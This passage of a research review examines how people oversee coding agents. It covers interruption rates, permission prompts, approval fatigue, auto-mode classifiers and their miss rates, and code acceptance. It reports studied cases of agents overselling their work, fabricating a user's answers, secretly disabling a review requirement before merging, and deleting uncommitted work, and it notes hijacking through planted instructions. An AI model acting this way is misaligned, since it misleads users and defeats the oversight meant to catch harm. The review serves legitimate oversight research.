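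Product defaults offer another explanation. Every user at that time started with manual approval, so some of the rise in auto-approval reflects people finding and changing a setting, as Anthropic acknowledges. Changing that setting could also raise the interruption rate, even if people watch no more closely than before. A person who receives permission prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, but a person on auto-approve has to interrupt it to make the same objection.

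A later product change could help test whether removing prompts is enough to increase interruptions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If removing prompts is enough, newcomers should have interrupted more since then. SWE-chat's interruption rate stayed stable through September, but that covers only a few weeks after the change, and many of its volunteers may already have turned prompts off.

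Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic found that interruptions become more common as tasks grow more complex. People seem to have become more ambitious in what they ask of agents. OpenAI reported that in May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that a model estimated these task lengths, using requests from people who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

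Anthropic's later study of Claude Code comes closer to separating experience from the choice of task. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. A novice's message typically led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12, and a gap appeared in every kind of work and every band of task value. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions. This compounds to about 41%, compared with a raw difference of 140%, so differences in tasks, users and models seem to explain more than half of the gap. These results apply only loosely to the earlier findings, because an expert in the subject may be new to Claude Code.

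Longer turns could make the rise in interruptions misleading. If turns lengthen with experience as they do with expertise, from 5 actions to 12, then a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would be a fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

An interruption also doesn't always show that someone was reading the agent's work. In 17% of the interruptions Claude classified, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which a user can often notice without looking at the code. Many people also divide their attention. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that more than 60% of Codex users run several tasks at once at some point in the day. The evidence shows that experienced users intervene differently, but not that they supervise more closely.

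### Human involvement in simple and complex tasks

Anthropic found a related pattern in agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for highly complex goals, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, though it cannot measure users' experience in this data.

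Both percentages are upper bounds because Claude sometimes overcounted human involvement. Many transcripts contain text from people who aren't directing the agent, such as a message the agent has to moderate. At least a third of tool calls for highly complex goals therefore had no person visibly involved. The bounds cover only involvement that appears in the transcript, and someone may have reviewed the results elsewhere.

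The size of the 20-point gap is less certain than the direction of the error. The true gap would be smaller if Claude made this mistake more often on simple tasks, and larger if it did so more often on complex ones. The sample also includes safety tests and other evaluations that Anthropic could not reliably separate from real work.

### The deployment overhang claim

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, people could leave agents alone for longer, at least on suitable tasks, without getting worse results.

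The longest turns lengthened steadily between October and January instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product contributed, and that existing models could already have done more. Jellyfish Research later saw a less even pattern. The 99.9th percentile run length for Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of Opus 4.6. This temporary jump fits better with people trying out a new model than with run length depending closely on the model's capability, which a lasting jump would have suggested, counting against Anthropic's inference.

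The other main evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who saw Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks double between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This does not establish that capacity was going unused, because the agent may have improved and people may have given it more autonomy as it became able to use it. Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees may be unusually skilled at using the product.

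More recent evidence from Anthropic is consistent with an overhang. Business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. But these users had chosen the mode, so it may not have caused the increase, and the number of pull requests does not measure code quality.

Short turns can also be appropriate. The most common specific request in SWE-chat is to explain existing code or behaviour, which accounts for 18% of messages and rarely calls for an hour of work. A short median turn is therefore weak evidence that people are holding agents back.

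The overhang claim would be weaker if results got worse when people gave agents more freedom. SWE-chat's high pushback rate is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because an agent that misunderstands a request can build more on the mistake during a longer run. A direct test would randomly assign similar tasks to shorter or longer unattended runs, then compare the finished code and the time people spent repairing it. If there is an overhang, quality should hold up in the longer runs. If those runs needed much more repair, people would have good reason to keep them short.

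## When does the agent itself stop to ask, and is its report of the work reliable?

A person who isn't watching a long run depends on the agent to stop when it is unsure what they want and to report truthfully what it did. A wrong guess at the tenth of 160 tool calls can affect the next 150, and the closing summary may be all the person reads about them. If the agent lists its guesses there, the person can still correct them, though late, but if it says only that the work is finished and tested, the person has little reason to open the diff.

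### How often do agents ask?

The two main sources disagree about whether Claude Code asks questions more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does in 500,000 interactive sessions, and that it asks over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a content-management company, Anthropic's figures show that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asks questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupt it in 7.1%. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked questions in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on the coding mode, and people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%.

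Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a stop. Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and work out why the agent had stopped, so a question typed at the end of a reply could count. Baumann and colleagues give AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a set of options, as an example of a stop. If they counted only calls to that tool, they missed every question the agent asked in plain text.

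Anthropic's list of reasons suggests that this could matter a lot. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), which suits a set of options. It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), or get approval for an action (11%), all of which an agent can easily do in plain text. If it used the tool only for choices between approaches, and these made up the same share of stops on complex tasks, counting tool calls would lower the 16.4% to 5.7%, below the interruption rate.

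About 15% of the interruptions in SWE-chat came when Claude Code presented a plan, at which point the agent had already stopped to consult the person. Counting these as agent stops instead would lower the interruption rate from 4.5% to about 3.8% and raise the rate of agent stops to about the same level. Anthropic also warns that plan mode may affect its own result.

The mix of tasks also affects the question rate. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns that involved writing code, but in 2.7% of turns spent explaining or testing it. The most common type of user in the dataset gives precise technical instructions, which leave less to ask about. The date is a weaker explanation, because SWE-chat's question rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026 and Anthropic's data run into early 2026. The sources' different ways of ending a turn have little effect on the rate.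 If 31 turns in 1,000 contained a question and each question split its turn in two, the rate would fall only from 3.1% to 3.0%.

### Do the questions come at the right moments?

Anthropic takes the fact that Claude stops to ask more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The reasons people interrupt suggest that Claude also fails to ask some useful questions. People supplied context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and Claude might have obtained some of these earlier by asking. Asking would not have helped in the 7% of interruptions where people wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing the code, and would probably have helped in few of the 5% where they changed their requirements.

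These percentages are rough because Claude sorted the reasons into groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which covers similar analyses, advises readers to treat such groupings as interpretations. When Claude has to make a judgment about every conversation, it makes one even if the conversation contains little evidence.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of missed questions. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, about 28% from an early release of SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from coding agents. A language model identified episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass discarded nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118.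 Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

| What the agent did | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Built infinite scrolling instead of separate pages | 27.0% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | Claimed a deployment had succeeded when it had not | 22.6% |
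| Wrote faulty code | Caused tests or compilation to fail | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | Changed code when asked only to explain it | 10.2% |
| Ran commands incorrectly | Used the wrong file path | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can involve several failures. In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer, the request left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. These make up about 12% of all episodes, and a well-timed question could have prevented many of them. A question would have helped less in the largest category, where the agent had usually received a clear instruction and not followed it.

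### Who notices the failures, and who fixes them?

Tang and colleagues counted only failures that drew a visible objection from the developer, so their count leaves out any that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed in an editor without comment.

The logs do not show how 90.7% of the episodes ended. In the other 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after pushback 91.5% of the time, the developer took over 5.5% of the time, and the agent corrected itself 3.0% of the time. The last figure understates how often agents correct themselves, because an agent that repairs its own mistake before anyone objects usually leaves no episode to count. Agents corrected themselves more often after running a command incorrectly, where the error message often exposes the problem at once. They did so in about a fifth of those cases with a known ending.

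Most failures did little damage. Tang and colleagues' model classified 90.5% as only adding work for the developer or reducing their trust, 8.4% as causing damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes as causing damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote the project's git history and deleted uncommitted work. The model's severity ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of test cases, so these figures are approximate. Tang and colleagues argue that the damage stayed low because developers caught problems early, which is harder when an agent works alone for an hour.

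Their comparison of command-line agents with agents built into code editors gives some support to this concern. People tend to delegate broader tasks on the command line. Of the failures that caused damage, 31% on the command line affected the wider project, such as its version history or deployment, compared with 13% in editors. Command-line sessions had fewer failures per human message (0.05 compared with 0.13), but people who delegate more may also notice fewer failures.

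Failures per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the failures. Inaccurate reports are more common in command-line sessions, which became a larger part of the data in later months. Within each setting, the rise in that share was not statistically significant, so the evidence that agents' reports are becoming less reliable is weak.

### How often do agents overstate their success?

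User complaints are a poor way to count false reports, because a user who believes a false report may not complain. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the AI research lab Transluce, instead compares what agents told users with the logs. Transluce defines overselling as a message that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. The message counts only if the agent could easily have given an accurate account, for example by saying that it had not run the tests.

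Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed written rules. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe rating and could overturn it.

Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The lower figure covers only severe cases, so it is not the rate of all false success reports.

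Accounting only for sampling error, the severe rate is between about 1.4% and 2.2%. The judge's error is harder to assess, because Transluce checked its verdicts against a small set of hand-labelled sessions but gives no accuracy rate. Some of the judge's rules raise the count. A false claim counts even if the agent corrects it three turns later, and so does an unsupported claim about a side issue. Other factors lower the count, since the judge had to treat cases with unclear evidence as not severe, and Transluce found misleading omissions harder to detect than false statements.

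In one of the milder cases, a link was missing from a website's menu. The agent fixed the cause and listed the link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The user could check that claim at a glance. In a severe case, the agent asked the user sixteen questions through a faulty tool that returned only blank answers. It made up an answer to each, committed the answers to a file that other agents would treat as final, and told the user that it had captured their decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. This agent would have seemed unusually careful if judged by the number of questions it asked.

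A false report can also be an honest mistake. In one SWE-chat session, an agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. Under Transluce's rules, this would count as overselling if the agent had made the claim without trying the fix, but probably not if it had run a relevant test and seen it pass. Either way, the report would mislead someone who read only the summary, so the rate of overselling understates how often reports of success are wrong.

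A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. In an example from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent truthfully told the user that the automated checks had passed and that it was merging the change. It did not mention that it was about to turn off the project's requirement for an approving review, which it turned back on after the merge. Transluce counts this separately, as monitor evasion, and found severe cases in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Almost half of these cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit review rules for agents to break.

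These rates may not apply to other teams or newer models. The judge found overselling in 5.7% of Transluce's own coding sessions and severe overselling in 0.1%. The reason for the gap is unclear because the users, tasks and models may all have differed. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The rates may also be too low for long runs. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the Redwood Research essay that inspired Transluce's study, suggests, based on one heavy user's impressions rather than measurements, that such behaviour is more common and more visible when agents work autonomously for long periods on tasks that are hard to check.

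### What happens to someone who reads only the summary?

If a developer runs 200 sessions and reads only the agent's closing summary each time, the expected number of sessions in which the agent oversells its work is 200 times the rate of overselling.

| Rate used | Any overselling | Severe overselling | Chance of at least one severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 69 sessions | 3.6 sessions | 97% |
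| Transluce's own sessions | 11 sessions | 0.2 sessions | 18% |

The last column is calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, where *p* is the severe rate, which is correct only if sessions are independent. Tang and colleagues found that failures cluster. A session had a 52% chance of containing a failure if the previous session in the same repository did, and a 34% chance otherwise. If severe overselling clusters in the same way, more developers would see none in 200 sessions and a few would see many, though the expected numbers would stay the same. Some cases would not appear in the closing summary, because Transluce also counted claims made earlier in the session.

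Occasional spot checks would often miss severe cases. At SWE-chat's rate, a developer who thoroughly checked 20 of the 200 sessions at random would have a 30% chance of finding a severe case. If they found none, they might conclude that the summaries were safe to rely on.

A rate of 1.8% also makes the summaries look more dependable than they are when a session has gone badly, which is when accuracy matters most. Most sessions give the agent little opportunity to mislead, because an agent that has done the job properly can truthfully report success. Baumann and colleagues' model gave 12.5% of SWE-chat sessions a success score below 50 out of 100, which would be 25 of the 200. If all 3.6 severe cases fell among those 25, about one poor session in seven would come with a severely misleading report. The true proportion is probably lower, because an agent can also make a false claim about a side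 issue in a session that otherwise went well.

A developer can reduce the risk of relying on a false report by asking the agent for claims that are quick to check. In one session, the agent reported that 256 tests had passed, which matched the output of the command it had run, and Transluce judged the report accurate. A developer can rerun that command without reading the rest of the log, but still needs to look at any changes to the test files.

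## Do people read the actions they approve while an agent is working?

Many people don't read the actions they approve closely enough to notice a dangerous one. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. Approving a command without reading it carefully can do more harm than skimming the agent's closing summary, because the command takes effect immediately. But the experiment has serious limits, and the figure companies quote most often, the share of prompts that people approve, is a poor measure of attention.

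### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in March, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Users of Amazon's coding agent Kiro approve requests at almost the same rate. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that during one week of command-line sessions, Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

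Anthropic believes many users approve prompts reflexively, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even a very careful person would approve nearly all of them. Suppose two prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user refuses both, plus 28 harmless ones because she wants the job done differently, while a careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless user has only a 6% chance of stopping even one of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's automated reviewer examines every request it receives and still approves about 99%.

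Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission requests that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject. These figures show that people don't approve everything the agent proposes. However, people expect to revise a plan, while a command often carries out something they have already asked for. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, found that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. The gap may therefore depend as much on what people can understand as on how carefully they look.

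### How people avoid the prompts

People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. An allow-rule is a standing instruction that lets matching actions run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. A narrow rule might allow only the project's test command. But Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything. Anthropic doesn't say whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users had a very broad rule.

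Some 62% of users had also either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Prompts were bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions, compared with 13.4% of sessions in Kiro. In its internal traffic, OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox.

People sometimes choose these settings to get rid of a prompt, not because they have carefully decided to trust the agent. In a small user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Dismissing a prompt this way grants a lasting permission. The approval rate doesn't capture this because it covers only the prompts that people still receive.

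### One dangerous command in each session

Researchers can't tell whether people are paying attention without knowing which requests those people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

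The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the check alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked 6, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
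| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the software check alone. People responding to prompts were a poor backup for the check in this setting, because they blocked only 5% of the commands it let through, compared with about 15% of those it also blocked.

Testers' attention also seemed to decline as they answered more similar prompts, a pattern called approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Fatigue during the session also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them early in a session.

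Several things limit how far the result applies to ordinary work. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results a week before making auto mode the default on several plans. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command and knew less about what belonged in the project. But they may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Their level of programming experience is also unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but paid developers in the caption of its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog.

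All the planted commands were also clearly dangerous. Many harmful actions look ordinary and are wrong only in context, such as deleting a branch other than the one the user meant. A developer who knows the project might do better than the testers on such cases, and the check might do worse than 89%.

Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the check refused in the study. This matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

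The study is therefore good evidence that people can miss obvious danger among routine prompts and that a check can catch much of it, but weaker evidence that developers working on their own systems would miss 86%.

### What developers report about their own attention

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another saw so many similar requests that they "stopped caring".

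Most people try to save their attention for requests that look risky. About 77% said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, as long as the dangerous ones do look risky.

The survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly found that 64% of its 203 respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Because this figure combines seven types, it is higher than the share for any one of them. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

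Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. People who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review than people who didn't (70% versus 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect warnings alone to help, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

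These surveys can't be compared directly with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. People may exaggerate how carefully they read, and someone can read a command closely without understanding what it will do.

Salerno and colleagues also caution against treating repeated approval as a preference, because a product that learns from past clicks may turn a tired user's habit into a permanent permission. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest that products let people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach.

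### How automated approval works

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes through version control. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones so that risky commands can't skip the classifier.

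The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence the decision. According to Anthropic, the classifier must judge whether the user authorised the action, not merely whether it would help with the task. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

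When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach, as it does after a person refuses one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so the 97% approval rate describes a setup many users no longer have.

In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, a separate agent, rather than a person, reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

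In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. The proportions depend on the kind of work and the settings.

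Showing people fewer prompts may not help much unless each one also makes the consequences clear. A person who sees three prompts can give each one more thought than a person who sees 720, but in Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

### How much do automated checks miss?

Published miss rates range from zero to 81%, depending largely on the test:

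- In March, Anthropic found that its check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, a sample small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.
- The same check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to an outside destination.
- Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, tested auto mode on artificial attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.
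- In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review.
- Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and 0.7% of artificial attacks through planted instructions.
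- In an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a miss rate of 81.0%, which they attribute to a very different workload from the one behind Anthropic's 17%.
- Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, independently ran auto mode with a substitute model as its classifier and found harm in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when nothing checked the agent's actions.

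The 89% in the tester study is not a general success rate, because checks do well when an action is plainly dangerous but much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but says it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also wants more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions.

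Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm comparable to deleting rows from a live company database scored 7. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

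These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is. They could also differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 63 of them harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

The users also differed, because auto mode was optional at the time and those who chose it may have worked on different tasks. Many people using manual approval had broad allow-rules, so some of the harmful actions may never have triggered a prompt. The comparison therefore suggests that auto mode is at least no worse than manual approval in practice, where people often don't read, or even receive, a prompt for each action.

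### Would rules written in advance protect people better?

People could answer each permission prompt, leave the decision to a model, or set their own rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these three designs in a study of 113 people who had no professional software background. Everyone supervised an agent through the same simulated day of everyday tasks, such as email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

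In the group with rules, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
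| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people mostly used them to postpone the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. They had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The difference from approving every action was statistically significant, but the difference from automated review was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

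The automated reviewer let 8 required actions through and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 unrequested ones, which deserved a refusal. This saved people time in the experiment, but they still approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

Even so, people in Yan's study blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and unrequested actions made up more than a third of the total. Either difference could explain the better result, and so could the type of action, since buying a lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command. Yan's participants weren't developers and nothing real was at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to coding. Asking for approval of every action might also work less well in a longer session, since 18 prompts are too few to reveal much fatigue.

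### What happens when review fails

Public reports show that missing or uninformative prompts can lead to accidents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. The reports include confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the accidents and attacks caused damage that nobody could fully repair.

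Problems with user review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Six reports involved both problems. The agent's mistakes were a factor in 168 reports and flaws in the surrounding software in 218, so more careful review by users would have addressed only some of the problems.

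The reports can't show how much riskier it is to work without approval prompts. People are more likely to publish a disaster than an uneventful session, and auto-approve appears in 28% of the reports partly because many people use it. The collection also ends in the month Anthropic described auto mode as new, so it mostly covers agents running without an automated check.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that people should answer fewer prompts and have better ways to undo mistakes. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and reverse them, and the user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone,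 so the system still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### Should monitoring replace prompts?

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that asking people to approve every action is a poor safeguard. Frequent prompts interrupt the work, so people click through them or turn them off. An imperfect automated check is then better than what people actually do, even if it is worse than reading each action carefully. The person can then monitor the agent instead of approving each action, as many experienced users already seem to do.

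This argument is strongest for ordinary actions that are easy to reverse. It is weaker when a single command can cause permanent damage, because someone monitoring the agent may notice only after the command has run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, respondents who granted agents more autonomy were no more likely to use other safeguards, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

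Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues advise combining automated approval with a sandbox and human review when the stakes are high. Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

The two positions are compatible if prompts become rare and are reserved for serious decisions. But automatic approval protects nothing, and the testers approved most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. To be useful, a prompt would therefore need to explain what the action will change and whether anyone can reverse it. Someone also has to decide beforehand which actions are high-stakes, or the agent may never ask about them. Willison prefers to reduce the need for that judgment by running agents without access to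 data or tools that could cause serious harm, so that an agent without the live database's password, for example, cannot delete it even if nobody reads the prompt.

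## How much AI-written code is kept unchanged?

A person can approve every action an agent takes and still discard much of its code. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that people kept about 65% of the lines the agent had left in their files. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that projects merged 84% of pull requests made with Claude Code, and that 55% of the merged pull requests contained a single commit. These figures don't measure how much of the code anyone read.

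### What "acceptance rate" can mean

People use "acceptance rate" and similar terms for several quantities with different denominators.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion acceptance | suggestions accepted in the editor | suggestions shown | later edits |
| Coding efficiency | agent lines that reach the commit | all lines the agent ever wrote | changes after the commit |
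| Code survival rate | agent lines that reach the commit | lines the agent left when it finished | lines the agent replaced, even at the person's request |
| Merge rate | pull requests merged | pull requests merged or closed | changes made before the merge |
| Single-commit share | merged pull requests with one commit | all merged pull requests | edits made before the first commit |
| AI share of code | committed lines that AI wrote | all committed lines | AI code that people discarded |

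The AI share of code, which is the percentage of committed lines that agents wrote, is easy to confuse with coding efficiency, which is the percentage of agent-written lines that get committed. If an agent writes 10,000 lines and the person commits 100 of them and adds none of their own, the AI share is 100% and the efficiency is 1%. In SWE-chat the two happen to be close, with an AI share of 55.3% and an efficiency of 59.4%.

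Companies usually publish the share of their code that AI writes. According to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The 75% figure doesn't measure how much AI-written code the engineers rejected, or how much they rewrote before approving it.

### Early figures from code completion

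The first acceptance rates came from code-completion tools, which preceded coding agents. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, studied 2,047 users of GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Accepted suggestions averaged 53 characters, about one line of code.

Programmers soon changed many of the Copilot suggestions they accepted. After 30 seconds, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged, and after ten minutes 46% were. Including suggestions with less than a third of their text edited raises the ten-minute figure to 76%. Programmers accepted 27% of all suggestions shown, so only about 12% of those shown were both accepted and unchanged ten minutes later. The ten-minute persistence rate was therefore 12%, 46% or 76%, depending on the definition.

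Figures for other completion tools also depend on what is counted. At Meta, engineers accepted 22% of suggestions from an internal tool, but these made up 8% of the code they typed, according to *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023). *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users accepted 65.9% of suggestions, or 49.1% excluding those they later edited heavily.

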